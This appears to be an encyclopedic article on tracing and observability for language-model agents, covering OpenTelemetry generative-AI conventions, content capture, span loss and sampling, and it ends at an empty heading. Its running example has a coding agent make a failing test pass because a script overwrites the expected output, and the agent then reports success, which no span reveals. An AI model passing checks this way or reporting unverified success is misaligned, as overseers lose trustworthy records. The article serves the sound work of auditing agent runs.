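# Tracing and observability tooling for language-model agent runs

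## Agent runs, spans and traces

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as repairing software or arranging a refund. Agent tracing means recording, while the program runs, what it sends to the model, what the model returns, which tools it runs and what they produce. Engineers use these records to find faults and monitor cost and delay, while auditors and regulators use them to establish what an agent did. Observability platforms are products that collect, store and display the records. Engineers use "observability" to mean how much an outsider can tell about a program's workings from the data it emits.

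### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). To read a file or run a command, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model prompts, executes the tool calls it generates and returns the results. An agent run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the user's request to the final answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool named "shell" with a command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs the command,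 appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

A tool call in the model's output is a request and doesn't show that the tool ran. In the small teaching harness of *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), the software checks each call's identifier, tool name and arguments before acting on it. If a call names an unknown tool, the harness doesn't execute it and sends the model a rejection instead of a result. Because the harness has the request, the decision, the result and the time each took, it is the natural place to keep a log.

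Tools that the model's provider runs are an exception. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, Anthropic runs web searches, web fetches and some code on its own servers. The developer's harness usually receives the request and the result together, after the work is finished. It can log both, but the log depends on the provider's report of what happened.

### Where spans come from

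The usual format for these logs is older than language-model agents. Google engineers developed it for web services, and *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described it after more than two years of use. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each maintained by a different team. An engineer who saw a slow response often could not guess which service had caused the delay.

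In Dapper, a span records one timed operation. It has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span for the operation that caused it. The root span has no parent. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier and form a tree called a trace. Spans can also carry attributes, which are named values such as a web address or, for an agent, the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

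Instrumentation is the code that produces spans while a program runs. Sigelman and colleagues put theirs, under 1,000 lines of C++, into a few libraries that nearly all Google programs shared, so most teams had nothing to change. When one instrumented program calls another, it passes along the trace identifier. This is called context propagation, and without it the second program's spans would start a separate trace. An exporter then sends the spans out of the program, often to a collector. The collector is a separate program that receives spans from many sources and forwards them to a backend, which stores and displays them.

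OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes a common format and the libraries to produce it, now defines most of this vocabulary. It began in May 2019 as a merger of two earlier attempts, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus. In May 2026 its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gave it "graduated" status, which marks a mature project. OpenTelemetry's post about the graduation listed agent workflows among the needs still ahead, with conventions for them only now emerging.

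### Why web-service tracing did not fit

Dapper stored the name of each remote call but, for privacy and security, none of the data that passed through it. Its spans averaged 426 bytes. That is enough to find which service was slow, because the program's code already determines what each call means. But an agent's code is the same in every run, and the difference between a good run and a disastrous one is in the text. A span with the name "shell", a duration of two seconds and no error could record a command that listed files or one that deleted them.

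Content capture fills that gap by storing prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results. However, each model call resends the whole conversation so far, as Bolin points out, so the stored text grows with the square of the number of calls. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *d*, then *n* model calls contain *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 prompt tokens in total. Four calls contain 4*p* + 6*d*, and a hundred contain 100*p* + 4,950*d*. The stored text may also include passwords or personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, notes that the assistant exports no prompts or tool arguments unless the user turns on content capture.

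Sampling, the practice of keeping only some traces, assumes that important events recur, which isn't always true of agents. Tracing every request raised the average delay of a Google search cluster by 16.3%, and the first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, kept about one trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues saw little loss in this because a notable pattern in a busy service will appear thousands of times, but an agent may delete the wrong directory only once. Their approach for quieter services, recording every trace, works well enough for agents. Creating a span took about 200 nanoseconds on their machines, a tiny fraction of the seconds a model needs to reply, so most of the overhead of tracing agents comes from the recorded text.

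Web-service operators look for faults in error codes and delays, but an agent run can have the wrong outcome even when every operation succeeds. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two hypothetical but plausible examples. A scheduling agent has to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but it cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. In both cases, a person could find the mistake by reading the spans and their contents in order.

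### A run with eight spans

Sometimes even the full contents are not enough. In an invented but ordinary case, a program prints a monthly sales report with the wrong total because of a rounding error. A test compares the report with a correct copy saved in expected_report.txt, and fails. A user asks a coding agent to make the test pass. The agent reads the test, runs "make fix", runs the test again and reports success.

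"Make" is a common utility that runs lists of commands which a project's developers have written down under short names. In this project the list named "fix" tidies the layout of the code and then starts a script that saves the program's current output as the new expected_report.txt. The script prints nothing about it. With content capture on, the trace looks like this:

```
span  parent  seconds
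 1    none     0–40   agent run       "Make the failing test pass"
 2    1        0–6    ├─ model call   requests: read test_report.py
 3    1        6–7    ├─ tool call    read file: text of test_report.py
 4    1        7–14   ├─ model call   requests: run "make fix"
 5    1       14–18   ├─ tool call    run "make fix": "Done.", exit code 0
 6    1       18–23   ├─ model call   requests: run the test
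 7    1       23–33   ├─ tool call    run test: "1 passed"
 8    1       33–40   └─ model call   final answer: "The test now passes."
```

no span       14–18   make starts script; script overwrites expected_report.txt
```

The test passes because it now compares the wrong total with a saved copy of the same wrong total. Every span is accurate. The command ran, it returned exit code 0 (the conventional signal for success), and the test passed. But none of the eight spans records the overwriting of expected_report.txt that made the test pass, which happened during the four seconds of span 5.

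The model had no information about the file change either. The harness returned only the word "Done." and a zero, and the model's prompts contained nothing else, so its final answer was not necessarily a lie. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's output includes the files its tools change on the machine as well as its closing message. Here a tool changed a file that neither the model nor the harness had named.

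Changing a test's expected output can be legitimate. The prompt for Google's automatic repair agent, described in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), says that a fix "might involve updating expected values in tests". Google has triggered the agent on more than 2.5 million code changes with failing tests since October 2025. In one case from *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests, updating the expected output would have been the right fix. An agent added four sound tests to Catch2, a C++ testing library. The new tests changed the library's overall output, which an older test compares with a saved copy, so the older test failed although nothing was broken. A new expected file can repair a test or disable it, depending on what changed in the file and why, so a reader needs to know that the file changed before they can judge the change.

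### Recording from inside and from outside

The eight spans come from integrated instrumentation, which records from inside the agent's framework or harness. The developer wraps the functions that call the model and run the tools, or registers callbacks that the framework invokes before and after each step. Boundary interception records from outside the agent, at a point its traffic has to cross: a gateway in front of the model, a protocol between harness and tools, or the operating system. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. Most of the logging systems they compare record from inside the agent, and they cite only two that combine records from inside and outside.

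Each method would record a different part of the example. Callbacks in the harness can record that "make fix" was the run's second tool call and which model reply requested it, but not what happens inside a process that the tool starts. A gateway between the harness and the model would record the four model calls. It would also record the three tool results, since each returns to the model in the next prompt, but only in the form in which the harness passed them on. A recorder in the operating system, the approach used by the research systems AgentSight and ExecWeave, could record the script writing to expected_report.txt. It would log a process number and a file, but identifying the agent and the request that started the process would require other evidence.

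Developers could extend the inside view by also instrumenting the script. With context propagation, this would add a ninth span under span 5. Wong and Chen (2026) grant in *ExecWeave* that a sufficiently instrumented program can put almost any fact into a span. They object that spans still contain what the program reported, which is not independent proof of what the machine did. This approach is also impractical because an agent can run any script in a repository, and hardly anyone will have instrumented them all beforehand.

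### Coverage, fidelity and checkability

The value of a record of an agent run as evidence depends on its coverage, fidelity and checkability. Coverage is how much of what the agent did and caused was recorded. Fidelity is whether the record matches what happened. Checkability is whether a person can use the record to establish, in a reasonable amount of time, what the agent did.

Gaps in coverage are hard to notice because a trace doesn't list the spans it should contain. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace "implicitly" by its spans, so a trace consists of whatever spans arrived, and nothing marks the absence of an operation that produced none. Google had the same problem with Dapper. Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate what share of the company's processes supported tracing, because Dapper couldn't detect a process that emitted nothing. In the example, the trace covers all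 of the agent's own steps but misses their effects at the point where the test stopped being meaningful.

A trace can contain every span and still misrecord the run. Joshi tested a self-built harness and found that when a model's reply broke off without a stop signal, the harness stored the fragment as a complete answer. Joshi also describes harnesses that match results to calls by order of arrival. If two calls run in parallel and the later one finishes first, these harnesses mark the wrong call as finished. In the teaching example in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the timestamps show a child span lasting four hours under a parent that lasts half a millisecond, with no warning in the record. A span's status is also weak evidence that a trace is accurate. The default value, "Unset", means that the operation ended without an error, and all eight spans in the example could carry it.

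How much a reader can check depends on their time and what else they can access. Eight spans take a few minutes to read, but Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and nobody reads those prompts from end to end. The example is short enough that an attentive reader would see in span 3 that the test depends on expected_report.txt and might wonder what "make fix" does. To find out, they would have to open the project's list of make commands, or compare the files before and after the run in the project's version history, which takes a minute if the history still exists and they have access to it. From the trace alone, they can tell that the test passed but not whether anyone fixed the program.

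## OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The eight spans in the example run have labels such as "model call" and "tool call". Another developer could have named the same operations "llm.request" and "action", and OpenTelemetry's libraries would still have sent them. A semantic convention is an agreement on what to call each kind of operation, which attributes belong on its span and what each value means.

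OpenTelemetry (2026) explains the purpose of these conventions in a post on its instrumentation libraries. Developers working separately can instrument different libraries in different programming languages and still describe web requests in the same way, so one search or dashboard works for all of them. For agents, this would let an engineer or auditor read a trace from an unfamiliar harness without first learning its developer's private labels.

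OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still a draft. They cover model calls, tools, agents and workflows, and their attribute names begin with "gen_ai". A companion set covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools.

### Why valid data can disagree

OpenTelemetry's transport protocol, OTLP, specifies how a program encodes and sends its spans, but not what those spans mean. Boyu Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the blog of the gateway company TrueFoundry, that two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry and still disagree about what a model call means.

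Libraries often use different names from the conventions for the same data. According to a post in Vercel Community's *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, the Vercel AI SDK, a library for building AI features into web applications, stored the prompt as "ai.prompt.messages", while the convention's name is "gen_ai.input.messages". An observability tool that looks for the convention's name won't find the prompt unless someone has written an adapter.

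*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a set of conference slides by an engineer at the observability company Datadog, ranks 13 libraries and frameworks by how closely they follow the conventions. The ranking is one person's judgement, but Groves identifies specific faults. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a backend has to convert token counts to numbers before adding them up. OpenLIT wrote "gemini" where the convention has "gcp.gemini", and recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans. Groves warns that mismatched names make a dashboard show zeros without any error message.

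Token counts can also have the right name and type but measure different things. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to convert them to a common basis before calculating costs. Counts can differ when a provider caches the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charges less for it. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the input count should include those cached tokens. In an example trace from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a model call has 2,841 input tokens, 1,523 of them from the cache. If a provider reports cached and fresh tokens separately, a library that copies only the fresh count will record 1,318 for the same prompt.

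The convention requires an "error.type" attribute if the operation ended in an error, but its rules for tool spans don't mention exit codes. If an agent's shell tool runs a test that fails with exit code 1, one team may treat this as a successful tool call, because the tool ran the command and returned its output, while another may treat it as an error. A search for failed tool calls would then return different results from the two teams' data.

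### The operations

Each generative-AI span has a "gen_ai.operation.name" attribute, which identifies the type of operation. It also has a span kind, a general OpenTelemetry label for the span's role in communication between programs. CLIENT marks a call to another service, and INTERNAL marks work inside the program. The table draws on the page about model and tool spans and on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

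| Operation | What the span records | Span name | Span kind | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat | One call to a model | chat, then the requested model | CLIENT, or INTERNAL if the model runs in the same process | Provider, requested model, responding model, reason for stopping, token counts |
| execute_tool | One execution of a tool | execute_tool, then the tool's name | INTERNAL | Tool name, type and description, call identifier |
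| create_agent | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | create_agent, then the agent's name | CLIENT | Agent name, identifier and version, model |
| invoke_agent | An agent's work on a task | invoke_agent, then the agent's name if available | CLIENT for a remote agent, INTERNAL for one in the same process | Agent name, identifier and version, conversation identifier |

A fifth operation, invoke_workflow, is for work that follows a path its developers set in advance. The contributor wrisa (2026) submitted it in January, and version 1.41 of the conventions included it. Its main attribute is the workflow's name, and OpenTelemetry's attribute list gives "customer_support_pipeline" as an example. Other operations cover document retrieval, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and older forms of text generation.

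A chat span has separate attributes for the requested and responding models because the two can differ. In one of Greptime's examples, a program requests "gpt-4o-mini" and the reply comes from "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which is the name anyone trying to reproduce the run needs.

Version 1.41 also separated remote agents from agents in the same process. According to OpenTelemetry's release notes, copied in GitHub's *feat(semconv): update dependency open-telemetry/semantic-conventions to v1.41.1* (2026), the in-process invoke_agent span has no server address or token counts. The token counts appear on the chat spans below it, so tools can no longer count tokens twice by adding an in-process agent's total to the totals of its model calls.

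### The example run in the new vocabulary

The coding agent in the example runs on the user's machine, so its root span is an in-process invoke_agent span. There is no create_agent span, because no remote service had to set up the agent. With invented names and token counts, and with content capture off, the run looks like this:

```
span  parent  kind      span name                 other attributes
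 1    none    INTERNAL  invoke_agent test-fixer
 2    1       CLIENT    chat model-x              in 2,000  out 40  tool_calls
 3    1       INTERNAL  execute_tool read_file    id call_1
 4    1       CLIENT    chat model-x              in 2,640  out 30  tool_calls
 5    1       INTERNAL  execute_tool shell        id call_2
 6    1       CLIENT    chat model-x              in 2,680  out 40  tool_calls
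 7    1       INTERNAL  execute_tool shell        id call_3
 8    1       CLIENT    chat model-x              in 2,750  out 20  stop
```

"In" and "out" are short for "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" and "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens". The last value on each chat span is the reason the model stopped. It stopped three times to request a tool and once because it had finished.

The names show that the agent read a file, used the shell twice and stopped normally. But spans 5 and 7 have the same name, although one ran "make fix" and the other ran the test. The commands that would distinguish them are in the tool's arguments, which are missing.

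A reader can infer a little about the first command's output from the token counts. The prompt in span 6 is 40 tokens longer than the prompt in span 4, and the model's reply accounts for 30 of them. If the harness added nothing else, the tool's result took up about 10 tokens, so the command printed almost nothing.

### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry gives every attribute in a convention one of four requirement levels.

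| Level | Rule for the instrumentation | On a chat span | On an execute_tool span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Always set it | Operation name, provider | Operation name |
| Conditionally required | Set it whenever a stated condition holds | Requested model if available, error type after an error, conversation identifier if available | Error type after an error |
| Recommended | Set it by default if the value is easy to get | Responding model, reason for stopping, token counts, settings such as temperature | Tool name, type, description, call identifier |
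| Opt-in | Set it only if the user turns it on | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

The last row covers all the text of a run, including the messages, the system instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model) and the tool definitions (descriptions of the tools the model can request). The arguments and results of tool calls have the same level as the messages. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without containing anything that the user asked, the model replied or a tool returned. The same levels apply if a developer records messages in separate events, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*.

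Version 1.41 relaxed this for tool definitions by adding a simplified form for instrumentations to record when content capture is off, according to its release notes on GitHub. In the example, a reader could then see that the agent had a shell tool available, but not what it did with the tool.

Content is opt-in for reasons of privacy and size, which also apply outside language models. In the same release, OpenTelemetry moved the text of GraphQL queries, which programs use to request data from web services, from recommended to opt-in because, according to the release notes, it often contains sensitive user input and has no fixed limit on its length. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an agent's prompts.

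A required attribute may still be inaccurate. According to OpenTelemetry's page, instrumentation should set the provider's name based on its "best knowledge", and the name may differ from the actual provider. Many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a developer can use OpenAI's client library to reach a model that OpenAI doesn't run. Instrumentation that identifies only the interface may then record "openai" as the provider. The server address and the responding model would help a reader catch the mistake, but both attributes are only recommended.

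The version of the page before 1.41 also only recommended the tool's name, so a span named just "execute_tool" violated no requirement. Version 1.41 required the tool's name in the span's name, and OpenTelemetry listed this as a breaking change, which means existing users may have to change their software.

### Three ways to handle content

OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for the text of instructions, inputs and outputs, and leaves the choice to the application's developer.

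By default, the instrumentation doesn't record the text. Many libraries let users change this with the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. Without the text, an investigator has only the names, times and counts in the example above.

A developer can also put the text on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the trace storage complies with them, such as in pre-release testing. Having everything in one place is convenient, but as Greptime points out, anyone with access to the traces can then read the prompts, and the text may exceed the backend's size limits.

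In the example, this option would restore the commands and results, but it would also repeat them in every later chat span. The text of test_report.py would appear in the input messages of spans 4, 6 and 8, and once more as the result of span 3 if the developer also captured tool results. The repetition is useful when a tool span lacks its arguments and result, because a reader can still find both in the messages of the next model call. A reader can also compare successive prompts to see whether a harness shortened or rewrote the earlier conversation.

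The third pattern is to keep the text in separate storage and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the operator can then control access to the text separately. For example, an engineer investigating slow responses can see the traces without seeing customers' messages. Greptime reports that most production teams end up using this pattern, but it gives no figures and sells a database that could hold the text.

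External storage also makes the record depend on a link. If an operator deletes the stored text after 30 days but keeps the traces for a year, the spans will contain broken links for eleven months. OpenTelemetry also hasn't yet settled on a common way to record the link, and the page has a "TODO" where it should describe one. Each developer has to choose an attribute for the link, and another company's tool won't be set up to read it.

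Even with content capture on, the stored text may differ from what the model received. The convention requires input messages to be in the order the program sent them, but a library may let its users filter or truncate them, and the convention doesn't require it to indicate that it has done so. The library may also let a developer install a hook, a function that receives the messages before the library records them. The hook can upload the messages to storage and can also change them. If the library also records the messages on the span, it should run the hook first and record the changed version.

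This is a sensible way to remove a password or a patient's name, but the prompt in a trace may contain no sign of the operator's filters and hooks. An auditor who finds a prompt there should therefore ask which ones the operator had installed.

With full capture and no filters, the example trace again contains everything from the original eight spans, but it still doesn't show that expected_report.txt was overwritten. The list of operations has no entry for a file written by a process that a tool started.

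### From single messages to whole conversations

According to Groves, several projects invented their own vocabularies for tracing language models in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had one. They included OpenLLMetry, Langtrace and OpenInference, which still competes with OpenTelemetry's. OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, with the modest aim of standardising attributes for model calls, such as the model's name, token counts and latency. According to OpenTelemetry's *Releases*, the first conventions for generative AI clients came out that year in version 1.26. Groves describes the next two versions as sparse, with nothing for tools or agents.

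The early design recorded each message as its own event. A system instruction, for example, produced an event named "gen_ai.system.message". OpenTelemetry's conventions already specified then that libraries should not capture message content by default, so the opt-in rule is older than the present format.

Version 1.37, in mid-2025, replaced these events with three attributes, which hold the system instructions, the complete list of input messages and the output messages. A library can put them on the span or on a single event that covers the whole model call. Greptime explains that long conversations had produced many small events that were hard to search and to match with one another. A reader can now open one chat span and see the whole prompt for that call. The same release renamed the provider attribute from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name".

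The following releases filled in the rest of an agent run:

| Version | Main additions for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Whole message lists, new name for the provider attribute |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls, an event for evaluation scores |
| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol |
| 1.40 | Document retrieval, cached-token counts, agent versions, better support for tools that run on a provider's servers |
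| 1.41 | invoke_workflow, separate spans for remote and in-process agents, reasoning-token counts, tool name required in the span name |

The change in version 1.37 left two formats in use, because OpenTelemetry told libraries that already emitted version 1.36 or earlier to keep doing so by default and to offer the newer format behind a setting. This protects existing dashboards. In May 2026, Groves found that OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still produced a format derived from version 1.28 unless the user changed the setting. A search for "gen_ai.provider.name" would miss those spans, because the older format records the provider under "gen_ai.system".

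Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, part of a Taiwanese series on monitoring agents, explains that a dashboard may silently leave out part of the data after a library update changes an attribute name. Fngi suggests treating attribute names as a contract with a version number, converting old names before export, and checking regularly that the dashboard still covers everything it should. An archive of agent traces needs the same care, because someone who opens it five years later will have to know which version of the conventions each library followed.

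### Where the conventions stand

In mid-2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative-AI work out of its main set of conventions. It created a separate repository on 5 May, which had 123 open issues by 22 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). It then moved the definitions there in version 1.42 of the main conventions. A notice on the old page directs readers to the new repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), and the attribute list labels the old entries "Moved" (OpenTelemetry, *Gen AI*). Boyu Wang notes that the old definitions are deprecated only because they moved, not because the project is abandoning them. The separate repository lets the working group publish on its own schedule.

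When Boyu Wang checked on 21 August 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", which in OpenTelemetry means that names and structures may still change. The new repository had no official release. On 8 October, Fngi also described the conventions as not yet stable.

Some published accounts wrongly describe some or all of the conventions as stable. Business Tech Navigator reported in June 2026 that the working group had released a stable specification. In August, OpenObserve, an observability vendor, labelled the core chat attributes "Stable / Release Candidate" and told readers that they could safely build permanent dashboards on them. The tables on OpenTelemetry's page contradict OpenObserve's claim, because they list every attribute that begins with "gen_ai" as "Development". The stable attributes in the tables are the error type, server address and server port, which OpenTelemetry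 also uses for other kinds of software.

The conventions' draft status is an inconvenience for engineers, though Greptime calls building on them now a reasonable bet because the main concepts have settled. The draft status matters more to a buyer or regulator who wants to require "OpenTelemetry-compliant" agent logs. The requirement would need to specify a version and say whether content must be captured, because otherwise the phrase could cover a trace with either the 2024 or the 2026 names, or even one with no text in it.

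### Agents that write instrumentation, and a tool that checks it

The conventions only take effect when someone writes code that follows them. For each agent framework, an engineer has to find places in the code where spans can start and end, match the framework's operations to the convention's names, test the result, and fix it when the framework changes.

In November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* described an attempt to give much of the work of instrumenting frameworks to a team of agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the instrumentation. They then use a tool called Weaver to check the spans and other data the new code emits. Engineers review both the plan and the finished code.

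The check is useful because a language model may have learned an outdated version of the conventions. Groves warns that most existing instrumentation predates version 1.37, so a model will tend to reproduce the old names unless a developer gives it the current documentation. Groves's own slides contain a similar mistake, listing "gen_ai.usage.total_tokens" as a version 1.37 attribute when the tables on OpenTelemetry's page list only separate input and output counts.

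Weaver compares data with a registry, a machine-readable list of the names, types and permitted values in the conventions. OpenTelemetry also generates much of its documentation from this registry. Developers can use Weaver before release to find attributes that aren't in the registry, outdated names and token counts stored as text, all of which can make dashboards show zeros.

Weaver checks the form of the data it receives, which is only what the instrumentation emitted. If a bug in the example's harness prevented span 5 from being created, the trace would have no record of "make fix", but the other seven spans would still have the right names, kinds and attributes, and would pass. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentations record tool executions when they can, but a checker can't detect a breach of that recommendation from seven correct spans. It also can't determine whether a correctly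 formatted value is true, so a span that recorded the wrong command as a well-formed argument would pass too.

A reader of the seven spans might notice that the model requested a tool at second 14 and received its next prompt at second 18, with no span in between. With content capture on, they could confirm that the request has no tool span by matching identifiers. The model's output in span 4 would contain a request with the identifier "call_2", and no tool span would have that identifier. Either the harness rejected the request or the instrumentation missed its execution. The next prompt should show which, because it contains either the rejection or the tool's result.

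Developers can automate this comparison, but it only covers tool calls that the model requested through the harness. Testing an instrumentation more widely requires independent knowledge of what happened. One way to get it is to run a small agent with scripted steps and count the spans. If the script calls three tools and the trace has two tool spans, the instrumentation missed a call. Developers can compare their results with the new repository's reference implementations and its reports on which parts of the conventions each one supports. But a scripted test covers only the paths in its script, so an instrumentation could pass it and still miss a tool call that a real agent makes after a timeout or in a second process.

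## How spans are dropped, cut short or disconnected

A correctly created span waits in a queue inside the agent's process until an exporter sends it, usually to a collector, which forwards it to the backend for storage. All or part of the span can be lost at any of these stages. A span can also arrive complete but with a different trace identifier from the rest of its run, so someone reading that run's trace won't find it.

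### From the agent's process to the backend

OpenTelemetry's libraries hand over a span only when its operation ends. In the usual production setup, the finished span joins a queue, and a component called the batch span processor sends the queued spans in groups. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* lists the default limits, which developers can change:

| Setting | Default in December 2026 |
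|---|---|
| Finished spans the queue can hold | 2,048 |
| Spans in one export | At most 512 |
| Delay between exports | 5 seconds |
| Time allowed for one export | 30 seconds |
| Attributes on one span | 128 |
| Events on one span | 128 |
| Length of an attribute's value | No limit |
| Sampling | Keep every trace, unless the calling program decided otherwise |

Spans are exported at intervals, so a crash destroys the most recent evidence. Suppose the operating system kills the example agent's process at second 19, one second after "make fix" finished, and the last export was at second 15. The backend has only spans 2, 3 and 4. Span 5, which records the command, was still in the queue, and spans 1 and 6 were still open, so the library had not yet queued them. The script had already overwritten expected_report.txt. With content capture on, span 4 shows that the model requested "make fix", but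 no exported span shows whether the harness ran it.

A normal exit can have a similar effect. A command-line agent may stop as soon as it prints its answer. Unless the program first makes the library send its remaining spans, those from the last few seconds are lost. In the example, those would be the root span and the model call that produced the final answer.

One agent that produces eight spans in 40 seconds is unlikely to fill the queue, but a service that runs many agents in one process could. If 100 agents each finish a span every five seconds and the exporter can't send anything, the queue fills after about 102 seconds and the library starts dropping new spans. The *OpenTelemetry Environment Variables Reference* from Uptrace, an observability vendor, warns that this produces no errors, so the only symptom is missing spans at busy times. A longer queue can hold spans through a longer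 outage, but it needs more memory.

The limit of 128 attributes can also remove data. If a library gives every message two attributes, one for the sender's role and one for the text, 64 messages reach the limit. Putting the whole list of messages in one attribute, as OpenTelemetry's conventions have done since version 1.37, avoids this.

Operators often remove some data on purpose once spans reach the collector. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from CNCF, which hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's output as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Operators also remove data to protect privacy. In *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data*, Kröhling (2026) describes a bank where a Java program had started with a password on its command line. Although nobody at the bank had written the password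 to a log, the instrumentation copied the whole command line into an attribute on every span from that service, and those spans went to the bank's observability vendor.

Kröhling's company sells a tool for finding such data, but coding agents clearly have the same problem, since the commands they run may contain passwords. A rule that deleted every command line would have protected the bank, but in the example it would also delete "make fix" from span 5. A narrower rule that deleted only the passwords it recognised would keep the command but miss other passwords.

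The collector has its own queues, which fill up when the backend is slow. *OTel Collector metrics* (Praveen K B, 2026) explains that a collector can pass its health check while this happens, because the process still responds. Operators have to monitor its internal metrics to see refused data and failed exports. The blog post *OpenTelemetry Collector* adds that a collector short of memory loses the most data when load is highest, which is often during the incidents that engineers later want to investigate.

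Finally, backends delete old traces to save storage. In the example, an accountant might not discover the wrong sales total until the end of the year. By then, if traces expire after 30 days, an engineer could still read the code and its version history but would have no record of the agent's run.

### How large the text grows

Developers who turn on content capture soon have to deal with the size of the text. Take an agent that makes 200 model calls, where each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history and resends all of it. The first prompt has 1,000 tokens and the last has 200,000. The total is

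1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100,000.

The trace therefore contains about 20 million input tokens, although the conversation has only 200,000 distinct tokens of text. At roughly four bytes per token, one run takes up 80 MB, and its last prompt alone takes up 800 KB.

Tracing software is designed for much smaller spans. *告別 Batch Processor* (雷N, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese developers' site, gives 200 bytes as a possible size for a simple web request's span. The collector's batch processor groups spans by number, regardless of size, before sending them on. In the article's example configuration, it sends 8,192 at a time, or 1.6 MB at 200 bytes each. The average prompt in the 200-call run takes up about 400 KB, so 8,192 spans of that size would come to 3.3 GB.

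OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (2026) announced on 11 November that the project is retiring the batch processor. Batching is moving into the exporters' own queues. Most of the main exporters should batch by default from February 2027, and OpenTelemetry plans to remove the processor in May.

Operators can also limit the length of attribute values, and some backends impose their own limits. Truncation normally keeps the beginning of the text, which is the part of an agent's prompt that changes least. At four characters per token, a limit of 10,000 characters would fit only the first two prompts of the 200-call run. The input messages on the other 198 spans would all contain the same 10,000 characters. To find out what happened later, a reader would need the model's output messages and the results on the tool spans, if the developer captured them and they fit within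 the limit.

A developer could instead store only the new messages from each call, which would reduce the 20 million tokens to 200,000. But reconstructing any prompt would then require all the earlier spans, and losing one would leave a gap in every later prompt. Storing full prompts wastes space but is more robust to lost spans, because the last prompt contains nearly the whole run unless the harness has shortened the history.

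### Choosing which runs to keep

Sampling saves space by discarding whole runs. A library that samples at the start decides whether to keep a run as its root span begins, before the agent has done anything. The decision can depend on chance or on facts already available, such as which customer made the request, but not on how the run turns out. This uses few resources because the program never has to send the runs it rejects.

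Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times, 20 of those runs cause harm, and the company keeps a random 5% of the traces, or about 500. On average, one of these will be from a harmful run (20 × 0.05 = 1), but the chance that none will be is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one trace of a harmful run, the company would have to keep about 14% of all traces, and it would still lose most of those from harmful runs.

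A sample of 500 traces from 10,000 runs is enough to estimate the average cost or delay of a run, but even if all 500 are harmless, they don't show that the agent is safe. If 60 of the 10,000 runs had caused harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none of them in the sample. And if a customer complains about one particular run, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that its trace exists.

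With sampling after completion, the collector holds a trace's spans in memory until the run appears to be over and then applies rules. For example, it might keep every run with an error, every run longer than a minute, and 5% of the rest. This keeps more harmful runs only if the harm affects something the rules test. The example run took 40 seconds and produced no errors, so these rules would probably discard it. A rule that kept every run with a shell command would keep this one, but for a coding agent that could mean keeping nearly every run.

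The collector also can't reliably detect when a run has ended, so operators have to set a waiting time. If the collector waits 30 seconds after the first span arrives, it will decide whether to keep an hour-long run based on its first few steps. Waiting longer takes more memory. Holding 100 runs as large as the one above until they finished would take 8 GB.

### W3C Trace Context

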